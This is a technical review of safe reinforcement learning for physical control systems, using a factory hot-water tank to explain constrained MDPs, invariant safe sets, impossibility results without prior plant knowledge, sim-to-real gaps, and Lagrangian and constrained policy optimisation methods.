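# Safe control of physical systems without a physical model: guarantees, simulators and field evidence

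## Controllers, safety limits and the meanings of "model-free"

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make a series of decisions by trial and error, guided by a numerical score. Engineers have started to use it to control physical systems such as heating networks, power grids, chemical reactors, traffic lights and robots. It appeals to them because it can produce a working controller without anyone writing down the system's equations. The drawback is that the program makes errors while it learns, and in a physical system those errors can violate safety limits, such as the highest temperature a vessel can bear or the smallest safe distance between a robot arm and a person.

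A promise that a controller will stay within safety limits on average over many days is much weaker than a promise that it will stay within them at every moment. Researchers describe much of this work as "model-free", but there is usually a model of the system inside the simulator, the program in which the controller learned.

### A tank and its controller

A factory might store heat in a tank of hot water. Gas-fired units warm the water, and machines and radiators draw heat from it. The water must stay between 45 and 85 °C, and the consumers need 70 °C. These numbers come from a real heating network at the Technical University of Darmstadt, where Lademann, Vincent and colleagues studied a learned controller in *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (2026).

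Control engineers call the physical system the plant, whether it is a tank, a grid or a robot. Sensors measure the plant, a controller turns the measurements into an action, and devices such as burners and valves carry it out. The action changes the plant, and the sensors measure it again. In Darmstadt this feedback loop runs once every 180 seconds, so the controller makes 480 decisions a day.

The physics of a simple tank fits on one line. Haghighat Damavandi, Papurello and colleagues (2026), in *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control*, give a heat balance for a room, and with the terms renamed it serves for the tank:

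$$H\,\frac{dT}{dt} = \frac{T_{air}-T}{R} + Q_{in} - Q_{out}$$

Here $T$ is the water temperature, $H$ the heat needed to warm the tank by one degree, $R$ the resistance of the insulation, $Q_{in}$ the heat from the burners and $Q_{out}$ the heat the factory draws. Suppose the tank holds ten cubic metres of water and gains 100 kilowatts more heat than it loses. The water then warms by about 0.4 °C per control step and climbs from 70 to 85 °C in an hour and three quarters.

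Engineers have long used three kinds of controller to run such a tank. A rule-based controller follows fixed instructions, such as starting the boiler at 60 °C and stopping it at 75 °C. A PID controller (proportional-integral-derivative) sets the heat input from the current gap between measured and target temperature, the gap accumulated over time, and how fast the gap is changing. Model predictive control uses an equation like the one above to compute the best sequence of actions over the coming hours, applies only the first, and repeats the calculation at the next step. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) describes this method. A plant can use several controllers together. In Darmstadt, the learned controller decides which units run and at what setpoint, while the existing logic still handles pumps and valves. The old rule-based controller remains as a fallback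 controller and takes over if the tank leaves its limits.

In reinforcement learning a policy takes the place of the hand-written rule. A policy, written $\pi$, maps measurements to actions, and today it is usually a neural network. Researchers state the learning problem as a Markov decision process, or MDP, with four main ingredients. The state $s$ describes the plant at one moment: tank temperatures, heat demand, which units are running, the price of electricity. The action $a$ is the controller's choice; the Darmstadt team gave each of four components three settings, so there are 81 combinations. The transition probability $p(s' \mid s,a)$ says how likely each next state is. The reward $r$ is the score for the step, in Darmstadt a weighted sum that subtracts the cost of gas, electricity and maintenance along with penalties for temperature deviations and for switching units on. Learning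 means adjusting the policy so as to raise the expected total reward

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t r_t\Big],$$

in which the discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of rewards the further off they lie and $T$ is now the number of steps in a run.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, an assumption that *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues, 2025) states explicitly. It fits a real hot-water tank poorly. Hot water settles in layers, so three sensors per tank can't measure exactly how much heat it holds, and a burner that started two minutes ago may have sent out water that no sensor has registered yet. Designers compensate by adding variables to the state, such as how long each unit has been running, and accept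 that they can't observe everything in the plant.

### How strong a promise, and for how long

The simplest way to teach a policy the limits of 45 and 85 °C is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the tank is outside them. This turns the limit into a price. If a warmer tank saves enough money, the policy with the best score may be one that overheats it. A constrained MDP keeps the two matters apart. It gives each step a cost $c_t$ besides its reward, and asks for

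$$\max_\pi \; J(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad C(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} c_t\Big]\le d .$$

Let $c_t$ be 1 at any step where the tank is outside its limits (a violation) and 0 otherwise. Then $C(\pi)$ is the expected number of steps with a violation, and $d$ is the maximum allowed value of $C(\pi)$.

The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ means that the constraint holds only on average. If $d$ is five steps, or 15 minutes, a day, a policy could keep the tank inside its limits on 95 days out of 100, leave it outside for 4.8 hours on each of the other five, and still satisfy the constraint, because the average is 4.8 steps a day. Bloor and colleagues, whose own example is a process with a maximum temperature, call this "statistical safety" and consider it insufficient for most engineering systems. Many formulations also discount the cost in the same way as the reward, which weakens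 the guarantee further. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a violation one day ahead counts for less than one percent of a violation now.

A stronger guarantee limits the probability of a violation. Brunke and colleagues require the constraint to hold with probability at least $p$ at each step. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a version in which the plant stays in the safe set over the entire run with probability at least $1-\delta$. If each step is safe with probability 99.9% and the steps are independent, the tank has only a 62% chance of getting through a day of 480 steps without a violation. Tank temperatures drift slowly, so bad steps would cluster and the real figure would probably be higher, but without assuming independence, the per-step guarantee ensures only 52%.

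A strict enough bound on the average number of violations also gives a guarantee for the whole day. If the expected number of steps outside the limits is at most 0.05 a day, at least 95% of days pass without a violation, since the chance of one or more bad steps cannot exceed their expected number. The converse does not hold, because a policy with 95% clean days may spend the remaining days entirely outside the limits, for an average of 24 bad steps a day. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* makes the same point more generally, noting that a constraint on average cost can imply the probabilistic constraint if the cost is chosen suitably, but that the two are not equivalent.

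The strongest guarantee is a hard constraint, here that the temperature stays between 45 and 85 °C at every step of every run. A controller cannot guarantee this by checking only the current temperature, because the plant may be within its limits but already unable to stay there. *Implicit Safe Set Algorithm for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, He et al., 2024) gives the example of a vehicle that has not yet hit an obstacle but is moving too fast to stop in time. A tank at 84.8 °C with a slug of hotter water already in the pipes is in the same position. Hard guarantees therefore rely on an invariant safe set, a set of states within the limits from which some available action always keeps the plant inside the set. A safety filter is a component that replaces any action that would take the plant out of this set.

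All these guarantees are conditional. Brunke and colleagues write that they can come only from the assumptions and structure written into the problem. For the tank, one assumption might be that the factory never cuts its heat demand by more than 100 kilowatts within a control step. If a production line trips and demand falls by 300 kilowatts in one step, the tank may overheat even though the proof is correct.

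Safety guarantees also differ in whether they cover only the finished policy or the learning period too, when the program is still trying actions to see what happens. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, note that methods which treat safety as part of the objective can be unsafe during training, above all at the start. This hardly matters in a simulator, where no real equipment is at risk, but it matters a great deal on the plant. The strongest combination on the list is hard safety in both periods, and the weakest is statistical safety for the finished policy. Bloor and colleagues write that process plants typically need the first, whereas the standard constrained methods offer the second.

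### Four things "without a model" can mean

In the textbook sense, a model is anything that predicts how the plant will respond to an action. A model-based learner builds or is given a model and plans with it, while a model-free learner adjusts its policy using only observed transitions. Each transition consists of a state, an action, a reward and the next state. This definition doesn't specify where the transitions come from, but a safety claim depends heavily on their source.

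The transitions that a model-free algorithm learns from most often come from a simulator. The Darmstadt policy is an example. Its learning algorithm, proximal policy optimisation, is a standard model-free method and contains nothing about heat or water. But Lademann and colleagues describe training the policy in a simulation written in Modelica, a language for physical modelling, with component models of the equipment, a copy of the control logic, and parameters calibrated on measurements from the site. A simulator fitted to one particular plant in this way is called a digital twin. The algorithm has no access to the simulator's physical equations, but they generate every transition it learns from, so any errors in the equations carry over into its training data.

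"Model-free" can also describe a safety check. Zhao and colleagues present a "model-free safe control algorithm" that queries a black-box function, which returns the next state for any state and action. "Model-free" here means that the algorithm needs no explicit equations for this function. Zhao and colleagues suggest using a digital twin or a neural network fitted to data. For the tank, the check would enter 83 °C and "boiler on high" into the simulator, obtain the predicted temperature after three minutes, and use it to accept or reject the action. The theorems treat the black-box function as the system's dynamics, so they apply to a real tank only as far as the function matches the tank's behavior.

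Krasowski and colleagues are more explicit about this dependence. They survey methods that combine model-free learners with hard guarantees, and state that the guarantees rely on "model knowledge", so "model-free" describes only the learner in these methods, not the proof. The model can be much simpler than the plant, but it has to include every safety-relevant behaviour the plant can show. They write that provably safe reinforcement learning does not apply where no such model is available.

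A third arrangement trains the learner only on a fixed log of past plant operation, without letting it try anything out. Bloor and colleagues cite a controller for the flatness of rolled steel strip that learned from factory records with no simulator. This is much closer to what "model-free" suggests, but the log is itself a partial model because it records what the plant did after certain actions in certain states. It also has no data on states the plant never reached under the previous controller. If the old rules always shut the boiler off at 75 °C, the records contain little or nothing about how the tank behaves with the boiler running at 82 °C, so the learner has to extrapolate near the limit. Producing the records also required someone who already knew how to run the plant.

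The remaining option is a learner that starts on the real plant with no prior knowledge. It is the only option that uses no model at all, and the least attractive for a plant with hard limits. Such a learner could first discover the 45 °C limit only by letting the tank fall below it. Learning would also be slow, since a million training steps take 5.7 years at 480 decisions a day. Formal proofs show that no learner can rule out violations without some prior knowledge. Lademann and colleagues think learning directly on their network is feasible if it includes methods for exploring safely and learning from few samples. An engineer who supplies a fallback controller, or starts the learning from a baseline policy already known to be safe, is adding prior knowledge of the plant.

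The overwhelming majority of published work relies on simulators. Da, Turnau and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Sim-to-Real Methods in RL*, write that policy learning is "mainly restricted within the simulators" because real data are scarce and bad actions costly. *Measure the Sim-to-Real Gap* (2026) finds that most studies in building automation, traffic, railways and river regulation never reached a physical system. It mentions a smart-home heating controller that used no explicit thermal model but was validated only in a custom simulator. For industrial energy systems, Lademann and colleagues report that most existing studies evaluate learned controllers exclusively in simulation. Even trials that reach hardware tend to start with simulated training, and all the related work they discuss took its training dynamics from a simulation model. None of these surveys counts how often authors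 use the word "model-free", so they give no exact share, but they agree that the transitions used for training come mainly from simulators.

### The gap between simulator and plant

If the policy learned in a simulator, or the safety check queries one, a promise about the plant depends on how far the two differ. Da and colleagues define the sim-to-real gap of a policy as

$$G(\pi)=\psi_{sim}(\pi)-\psi_{real}(\pi),$$

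where $\psi$ is any measure of performance, applied in the same way on both sides. They trace it to four places, which correspond to the parts of the MDP. Al Rafi, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) use the same division in *Sim2Signal*, a benchmark for traffic lights, and create each mismatch separately in a sim-to-sim test, in which a second, altered simulator plays the part of the real streets. For the tank, the four might look like this:

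| Place of the gap | In the simulator | At the real tank |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | The policy receives the exact temperature of every layer | Three slightly inaccurate sensors cover the whole height |
| Action | The boiler delivers full heat at once | The boiler needs several minutes to start |
| Dynamics | Ten cubic metres of evenly mixed water warm by 0.4 °C per step | Only half the water mixes, and it warms twice as fast |
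| Objective | The score counts fuel and electricity | The operator also wants fewer starts and less wear |

A mismatch in one place can affect another. As Da and colleagues point out, a late boiler start is a mismatch in the action, but it also changes the reward that follows. An engineer can measure a gap in travel time or temperature by running the same policy in both settings and subtracting one result from the other. This method fails for the objective if the real one contains terms that the simulator cannot compute. Al Rafi and colleagues instead train a separate policy directly on the real objective and measure how much worse the transferred policy performs on that objective.

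The size of the gap also depends on the choice of $\psi$. Most studies of the gap measure performance, such as average travel time or operating cost, and the gap in those measures can be small even when the real system breaks a limit. Suppose the simulated tank peaks at 84.5 °C every afternoon and the real one at 86 °C. The fuel bills may be almost identical, but if $\psi$ counts steps outside the limits, it is zero in the simulator while the plant has a violation every day.

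## Proofs that some prior knowledge is necessary

The proofs that no learner can rule out violations without prior knowledge are short enough to work through using the hot-water tank example. Each proof also shows which missing fact prevents the guarantee, which indicates how little an engineer would have to supply.

### No safe action at the limit

Ray, Nakahira and Kar (2024), in *Sample-Optimal Zero-Violation Safety For Continuous Control*, describe the plant by

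$$\dot{x} = f(x) + g(x)\,u ,$$

where $x$ is the state, $\dot{x}$ its rate of change and $u$ the action. The drift $f$ is what the plant does when the action is zero, and $g$ converts the action into motion. For the tank, $f$ collects the heat the factory draws, the losses through the insulation and any hot water returning from the pipes, while $g$ gives the degrees per hour that each kilowatt adds. A barrier function $\phi$ describes the limits: it is positive inside them and zero at the edge. For the tank's upper limit, $\phi = 85 - T$ will do.

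Their Theorem III.1 concerns a controller that has $g$ exactly, has no information about $f$, and receives only the present state. If $\phi$ has a non-zero slope somewhere on the edge, no policy of this kind can ensure zero violations. To see why, suppose the tank also has a cooler and stands at exactly 85 °C, and the controller chooses 200 kilowatts of cooling. Nothing in its information excludes a tank into which 300 kilowatts of unmeasured heat are flowing. That tank warms by about 0.4 °C in the next three minutes and breaks the limit at once. Choosing 1,000 kilowatts doesn't help, because the inflow might be 1,100. In general, for any action $u_0$ at an edge state $x_0$, the proof picks the drift $f(x_0) = -\nabla\phi(x_0) - g(x_0)u_0$, which cancels the action and adds a push outwards:

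$$\dot{\phi} = \nabla\phi(x_0)\cdot\big(f(x_0)+g(x_0)u_0\big) = -\lVert\nabla\phi(x_0)\rVert^2 < 0 .$$

The proof first fixes the controller's action and then constructs a plant on which that action fails. It therefore shows that no safety guarantee can cover every plant, though a controller may still be safe on some of them. The proof assumes that the drift has no known bound. If the pipe sizes show that at most 300 kilowatts of heat can enter, slightly more than 300 kilowatts of cooling at the limit is always enough, and the proof no longer applies.

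Schiffer and Janson (2024), in *Foundations of Safe Online Reinforcement Learning in the Linear Quadratic Regulator*, reach a similar conclusion for about the simplest plant one can control:

$$x_{t+1} = a\,x_t + b\,u_t + w_t .$$

Here $x$ might be the gap between a room's temperature and its target, $w$ is random noise, and the controller is given neither $a$ nor $b$. They write that no first action is guaranteed to be safe for every possible $a$ and $b$. Strictly, there is an exception, because their system starts at $x=0$, where doing nothing is safe for any $a$ and $b$. But doing nothing there gives no information about $a$ or $b$, because the next state is pure noise. That state is non-zero, so whatever the controller does next, a large enough $a$ would carry the system out of its limits. No second action is therefore guaranteed to be safe.

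A much smaller gap in knowledge can also rule out a guarantee. Suppose a technician has installed a mixing valve and nobody recorded which way it turns. The tank is at 84.9 °C and will warm by 0.4 °C in the next step if the valve stays put. One unit of valve movement changes the temperature by 1 °C, up or down. The controller must choose $u \ge 0.3$ if positive movements cool the tank, and $u \le -0.3$ if they heat it. No value of $u$ satisfies both conditions, so the controller cannot guarantee safety without knowing the valve's direction.

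This is compatible with Nussbaum's well-known result that a controller can stabilise certain linear plants without knowing the actuator's direction, because that result guarantees only where the plant ends up. *Funnel control of nonlinear systems* (2020) recounts how Morse conjectured that no smooth adaptive controller could stabilise every plant in this class without knowing the direction, and how Nussbaum proved the conjecture false. Nussbaum used a feedback gain that tries both directions. The survey *Funnel control* (2023) gives the example $k^2\cos k$, which swings between ever larger positive and negative values as $k$ grows, until a push in the right direction settles the plant. The method works whenever the actuator has some effect, but it may push in the wrong direction along the way, which would overheat a tank at 84.9 °C.

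### How little knowledge is enough

*Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) discusses how a learner could find out which actions are catastrophic without trying them, and groups earlier work by the assumption used to avoid this problem. Some authors assume full knowledge of the safety constraint, and others assume there is a fallback action that is always safe.

Schiffer and Janson assume known ranges for $a$ and $b$, both positive, and a known controller that is safe for the initial period. Apart from terms that vanish in long runs, the second assumption amounts to knowing at least one safe controller. They write that safe learning is "clearly impossible" without one. With both assumptions, their algorithms keep the plant's expected next position within limits throughout a run, with a probability that approaches one as the run gets longer. The guarantee covers the expected position because Gaussian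 noise has no maximum size and could push the real position outside any limits, even if the controller used the exact values of $a$ and $b$. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also starts from baseline policies and proves that they remain acceptable choices throughout learning.

Ray and colleagues assume less prior knowledge. They leave the drift entirely unknown, but give the controller a short history of states and actions, the directions in which the actuators push the plant, and upper and lower bounds on how strongly they push. The directions are often known from basic mechanics. For example, we know that a bicycle turns left when the rider steers left, even without measuring the stiffness of its tyres.

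Their algorithm lets an ordinary controller run the plant until $\phi$ falls to a chosen margin, for example when the water reaches 84 °C. It then measures how fast the tank has just been warming. Suppose this is 8 °C an hour at the last burner setting. That rate already includes the effects of both the unknown drift and the last action, so the algorithm doesn't need to separate them. To make the tank cool by 1 °C an hour, it only has to lower the rate by 9 °C an hour.

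Suppose the engineer knows only that each kilowatt changes the slope by between 0.05 and 0.10 °C an hour. The algorithm assumes the weakest effect, 0.05, and cuts the heat by just over 180 kilowatts. The true figure for ten cubic metres of water is about 0.086, so the tank cools by more than 7 °C an hour. The correction is larger than necessary but has the right sign. With several state variables, the algorithm makes the same calculation along each known direction and uses the more cautious bound.

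By Theorem III.2, a plant that starts within the margin never leaves it, and one that starts outside returns within a time equal to its shortfall in $\phi$ divided by the chosen recovery rate. The history can be arbitrarily short, as long as it isn't a single instant. The impossibility proof doesn't apply here because the drift changes continuously with the state. The drift a moment ago is nearly the drift now, so no plant that fits the measured slope can cancel the new action.

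The assumptions are still hard to meet in a real tank. The proof covers continuous correction, noiseless measurements and actuators without limits, but the Darmstadt controller acts every three minutes and a burner can only add heat. If the burner is running at 100 kilowatts, reducing the heat by 180 kilowatts requires a cooler. Ray and colleagues suggest a wider margin where actuators are limited, and leave noise and discrete time to future work.

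The theorem also requires as many independent actuators as state variables. It can therefore apply to a well-mixed tank with one temperature and one burner, but not to a tank with three layers and one burner. The bicycle that Ray and colleagues use to illustrate their assumptions also fails this requirement, because it has two state variables and only one steering angle. Their main learning experiment simulates a vehicle making a right turn, with four state variables and one steering angle. The algorithm had no violations in ten runs of 500 training episodes each, while two standard learning methods, including one designed for constrained problems, had some. This result is encouraging, but it is only simulator evidence because the theorem does not cover this vehicle.

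### Learning the limits from damage

An engineer who cannot supply even the push directions can instead accept some violations and try to limit them. Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty*, add a damage signal $D$ to the usual MDP, equal to 1 if a step causes a violation and 0 otherwise. From this signal their algorithm learns a barrier function $B^*(s,a)$, which is different from $\phi$: it rates each pair of state and action as safe or unsafe. It satisfies

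$$B^*(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[\log(1-D) + \max_{a'} B^*(s',a')\big],$$

where $a'$ is the next action. Since $\log 1 = 0$ and $\log 0 = -\infty$, only two values are possible. A pair gets 0 if some way of continuing avoids damage with certainty. It gets $-\infty$ if every continuation carries a risk, however small, because any positive probability multiplied by $-\infty$ is still $-\infty$.

This is a Bellman equation, which defines the value of a choice through the values of the choices that follow. Suppose every setting at 84 °C leads past 85 °C because hot water is already in the pipes. All pairs at 84 °C then get $-\infty$, and so does any setting at 83 °C that may take the tank to 84 °C, although that step causes no violation itself. The learner can thus recover an invariant safe set without any equations of the plant. In an earlier version by Castellano, Bazerque and Mallada (2020), *Assured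 RL*, the barrier for a given policy is zero exactly when the chance of ever causing damage is zero.

The learning algorithm begins with 0 everywhere, so it treats every pair as safe. It repeatedly tries a random pair that it has not yet excluded, and updates the barrier with the result. Some violations must come first because nothing except observed damage can produce the first $-\infty$. Until then the safe and unsafe pairs look identical. Castellano and colleagues acknowledge that unsafe events during training are unavoidable in this setting. What they bound is exposure, the number of times the learner tries an unsafe pair:

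$$\mathbb{E}[\text{exposure}] \le (L+1)\,\frac{|S||A|}{\rho}\,\log\big(|S||A|+1\big).$$

Here $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions, $\rho$ is a lower bound on the non-zero transition probabilities, and $L$ is the longest delay between an unsafe choice and the first chance of seeing its damage. The same expression bounds the expected time needed to find every unsafe pair.

The bound is finite but can be very large. Dividing the tank's range into 40 one-degree steps and keeping the 81 actions of the Darmstadt controller gives 3,240 state-action pairs. With a delay of five steps and $\rho = 0.1$, the bound is about 1.6 million trials, or nine years at 480 decisions a day. Castellano and colleagues admit that the bound is loose. The number of violations is also much smaller than the exposure, since each violation permanently removes the pair that caused it. But the algorithm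 is slow to exclude actions that rarely cause damage. In their simpler setting without states, it needs a thousand tries on average to exclude an action that causes damage once in a thousand tries.

The analysis also assumes that the learner can test any pair, for example by setting the tank to 84 °C and turning the boiler to high. This is easy in a simulator but would be expensive or forbidden on a working plant. The experiment with this method used a simulated robot that had to cross a five-by-five square around an obstacle. Learning the barrier took two million episodes. A learner that then used the barrier reached its goal in all 100 test runs, while an ordinary learner succeeded in 49 of 100, both after 20,000 episodes and after 50,000. The comparison doesn't count the two million episodes spent learning the barrier or the collisions that occurred in them.

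### Which unsafe actions matter

Finding every unsafe pair is often unnecessary. *On exploration requirements for learning safety constraints* (Massiani, Heim and Trimpe, 2021) considers a plant that already has a policy and a constraint that replaces each forbidden action with the nearest permitted one. Suppose that at 84 °C the policy selects 60 kilowatts, but anything above 50 is unsafe. The correct replacement is 50. If the constraint wrongly permits 60 or 65 kilowatts, the controller may apply an unsafe action, because both are closer to 60 than 50 is. Wrongly permitting 150 doesn't change the controller's action, because 50 is closer.

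The critical set consists of the unsafe actions that are at least as close to the policy's choice as the best safe action is. In this example, it is everything above 50 and up to 70 kilowatts. Massiani and colleagues prove that a constraint that permits the best safe actions produces the correct controller if and only if it excludes the whole critical set, so errors elsewhere have no effect. The learner can therefore explore by following the existing policy under its current constraint, which leads it to the critical actions it still wrongly permits.

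On a simulated one-dimensional hovercraft, this took 196 samples and four failures, the last in the 15th of 20 episodes. The learned constraint missed 43% of the safe pairs, but the resulting actions differed from the best safe ones by only 2% of the action range on average. Learning was helped by starting with a cautious constraint around the normal operating point. The saving also depends on the policy, because every unsafe action is critical for a policy that picks actions at random. Reinforcement learning keeps changing its policy, so the critical set changes during training, and Massiani and colleagues leave open how many more samples that would require.

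### Expanding a safe region without violations

Yang, Zheng and Li (2026), in *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration*, call safe exploration "almost impossible" with a completely unknown model, and ask how much a learner that must never break a limit can explore with a partial one. They start with an uncertain model, which gives each state and action a list of possible next states that must include the true one. A feasible zone is the equivalent of an invariant safe set for state-action pairs. For each pair in the zone, every listed next state must have at least one action that forms a pair in the zone.

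Exploration alternates between collecting data inside the zone, which shortens the lists, and using the shorter lists to enlarge the zone. The zone can grow only if data from inside it also shorten the lists for pairs outside it, where the learner isn't allowed to collect data. Yang and colleagues prove that this condition is necessary and conclude that the plant must have some form of continuity. They assume a known Lipschitz constant, which limits how much the next state can change when the present state and action change slightly. Observing the boiler at 82 °C then limits how it could behave at 83 °C. Many methods get a similar effect from Gaussian processes, statistical models with continuity built in. A proof in *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (2026) still assumes both a safe initial set and a Lipschitz constant.

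The process ends when the data cannot shorten the lists further and the lists do not allow a larger zone. This may happen long before the learner has found everything that is safe. On a simulated object moving along a line, exploration reached 100% of the largest possible zone when the learner began with an exact model of a small region around rest. It reached 0.44% when that region was half as wide in state and equally wide in action. The true Lipschitz constant was 1.73, and exploration still reached 100% with an estimate of 1.90 but only about 1% with 2.00. An estimate below the true value would void the safety guarantee, so an engineer has to err on the high side, and this example left little room to do so. On a pendulum, exploration stopped at about 52% with the standard settings.

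The knowledge each result assumes, and the promise it gives in return, are as follows:

| Result | Assumed knowledge | Promise |
|---|---|---|
| Ray and colleagues, Theorem III.1 | Exact effect of actions; present state only; no bound on drift | No policy can ensure zero violations |
| Schiffer and Janson, no prior knowledge | Linear form of the plant, but neither $a$ nor $b$ | No guaranteed safe action once the state is non-zero |
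| Schiffer and Janson, main theorems | Ranges for $a$ and $b$; an initial safe controller | Expected position stays within limits with high probability |
| Ray and colleagues, Theorem III.2 | Short history; push directions; bounds on strength; as many independent actuators as states; no noise or actuator limits | No violations from a start within the margin; return from outside |
| Castellano and colleagues | Finite states and actions; a damage signal; freedom to test any pair | Finds all unsafe pairs in finite expected time, after some violations |
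| Massiani and colleagues | An existing policy; a constraint that permits the best safe actions | Correct controller once the constraint excludes the critical set; failures possible before that |
| Yang and colleagues | Lists that contain every true outcome; a Lipschitz constant; a non-empty initial zone | No violations, but the zone may stay small |

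## Guarantees on average cost: constrained reinforcement learning

An engineer who has neither a Lipschitz constant nor a list of possible outcomes can still aim for the weaker guarantee of a constrained MDP, that the expected cost $C(\pi)$ stays within a budget $d$. A model-free learner can work towards this without equations by running a policy for a batch of days, counting the violations and using the daily average to estimate $C(\pi)$.

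### A price that adjusts itself

The most common approach combines the reward and the constraint in one expression, called the Lagrangian:

$$\mathcal{L}(\pi,\lambda)=J(\pi)-\lambda\,\big(C(\pi)-d\big),\qquad \lambda\ge 0 .$$

The multiplier $\lambda$ is a price per violation. For any fixed $\lambda$, maximising the Lagrangian is ordinary reinforcement learning with the reward $r_t-\lambda c_t$, which is just a penalty. The difference is that nobody has to guess the right penalty in advance. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the multiplier as a price that the algorithm learns. Training repeats three steps:

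1. Run the current policy for a batch of days and estimate $C$.
2. Adjust the policy slightly to increase the reward minus $\lambda$ times the cost.
3. Update the price: $\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda+\eta\,(C-d)\big)$.

The step size $\eta$ sets how fast the penalty per violation changes. Suppose the hot-water tank has a budget of five violating steps a day and $\eta$ is 0.02. A policy with 25 violations a day raises the penalty by 0.4 per update, while a policy with none lowers it by 0.1. When the penalty is zero, the learner ignores the limits.

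A suitable price exists if at least one policy keeps the cost strictly below the budget, a requirement known as Slater's condition. *Provably Efficient Safe Exploration via Primal-Dual Policy Optimization* (Ding, Wei and colleagues, 2020) also gives an upper limit on this price. For any policy strictly within the budget, the price is at most the reward that policy gives up compared with the best policy within the budget, divided by how far its cost is below the budget. For example, if the budget is five violations a day, and a cautious policy has three and earns 10 euros a day less than the best policy within the budget, the right price is at most 5 euros per violation.

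The right multiplier exists but is hard to find. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the multiplier is a running sum of past excesses, so it behaves like a PID controller with only the integral term, which reacts late and overshoots. Suppose a multiplier of 2 would be enough for the tank. With 25 violations a day, the multiplier reaches 2 in five updates, but if the policy takes another five to respond, the multiplier has already risen to 4. The policy then becomes so cautious that violations stop, and the multiplier needs 20 updates to fall back to 2. When it drops below 2, the tank starts to overheat again.

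Other researchers had already added the two missing PID terms, which dampens the swings but requires careful tuning for each task. Zhang and colleagues add a running estimate of the disturbances that raise or lower the cost, and replace the fixed budget with one that tightens gradually from the current cost to $d$. The gradual budget makes training smoother by tolerating some violations early on. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes oscillation as a widely recognised problem even with a single multiplier, and finds that it gets worse when a neural network sets a separate multiplier for each state.

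These swings only waste computing time in a simulator, but on the plant each one could mean days of overheating. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) notes that Lagrangian methods give no bound on violations during training.

### Limiting the size of each update

*Constrained Policy Optimization* (CPO; Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) checks the limit on average cost at every policy update, instead of gradually adjusting a Lagrange multiplier towards the right value. This is difficult because the data come from the current policy $\pi_k$, while the limit applies to the next one.

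CPO gets around this with the cost advantage $A_C(s,a)$, the extra future cost of taking action $a$ in state $s$ compared with what the current policy would do on average. If the new policy visits roughly the same states as the old one, its discounted cost is approximately

$$C(\pi)\approx C(\pi_k)+\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\pi_k,\;a\sim\pi}\big[A_C(s,a)\big].$$

The approximation is good only near $\pi_k$. CPO therefore searches within a trust region, the set of policies whose average Kullback–Leibler divergence from $\pi_k$ is at most $\kappa$. This divergence measures how differently two policies distribute their choices. Among the policies in the region whose estimated cost is within the budget, CPO picks the one with the highest estimated reward. Achiam and colleagues prove that the true cost of the new policy then satisfies

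$$C(\pi_{k+1})\le d+\frac{\sqrt{2\kappa}\,\gamma\,\alpha}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where $\alpha$ is the largest average cost advantage of the new policy in any state.

This guarantee covers every update during learning, which the Lagrangian method's does not, but the bound can be too loose to be useful. With $\gamma=0.99$, $\kappa=0.01$ and $\alpha=0.1$, the permitted excess is 140. If each violation has a cost of 1, the discounted cost of a run can't exceed 100 even when every step is a violation, so the bound rules nothing out. Reducing the excess to 1 with the same $\alpha$ would require a trust region about 20,000 times smaller.

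Achiam and colleagues also derive an update that keeps every policy within the budget if the first policy is within it. They don't use it because its steps would be too small in practice. Both results assume exact advantages, but a real learner has to estimate them from a limited number of runs.

### What a budget on the average permits

A constrained MDP treats policies with the same average number of violations as equally safe, however those violations are distributed across runs. Suppose training succeeds and the policy meets a budget of one violation per run on average. It might have exactly one violation in every run, or 1,000 in one run out of 1,000 and none in the others. If a run of the tank lasts 1,000 control steps, or 50 hours, the first policy leaves the limits for three minutes about every two days, while the second stays outside them for more than two days straight about once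 in 5.7 years.

The difference is also unlikely to show up in a training batch, since a batch of 100 runs has a 90% chance of containing no bad runs. When there are none, the estimated cost is zero and the Lagrangian update lowers the penalty on violations.

Tangri and Calliess instead limit the probability that the cost of a single run exceeds a limit $\ell$. Counting such runs directly is inefficient when they are rare, so they use Cantelli's inequality, which bounds this probability using only the mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$ of the cost per run. For a permitted probability $p$, the policy must have $\mu\le\ell$ and

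$$\Big(\frac{1}{p}-1\Big)\sigma^2\le(\ell-\mu)^2 .$$

With $\ell=5$ and $p=5\%$, the policy with one violation in every run has zero variance and passes. The policy with the rare disaster has a variance of 999, so the left side is about 19,000 and the right side is 16. The condition rejects this policy, although only 0.1% of its runs exceed the limit and the exact probability constraint would accept it. The extra caution is useful here, but it also excludes some policies that an operator would accept. The variance must also be estimated from data. If a batch doesn't include the bad run, the estimated variance is zero and the dangerous policy appears perfectly safe.

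### Staying within the budget while learning

*Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* notes that most work on constrained MDPs gives guarantees only after the policy has converged, or only in expectation. The paper's algorithm guarantees safety at every step with high probability, but only if the state each action leads to is known in advance.

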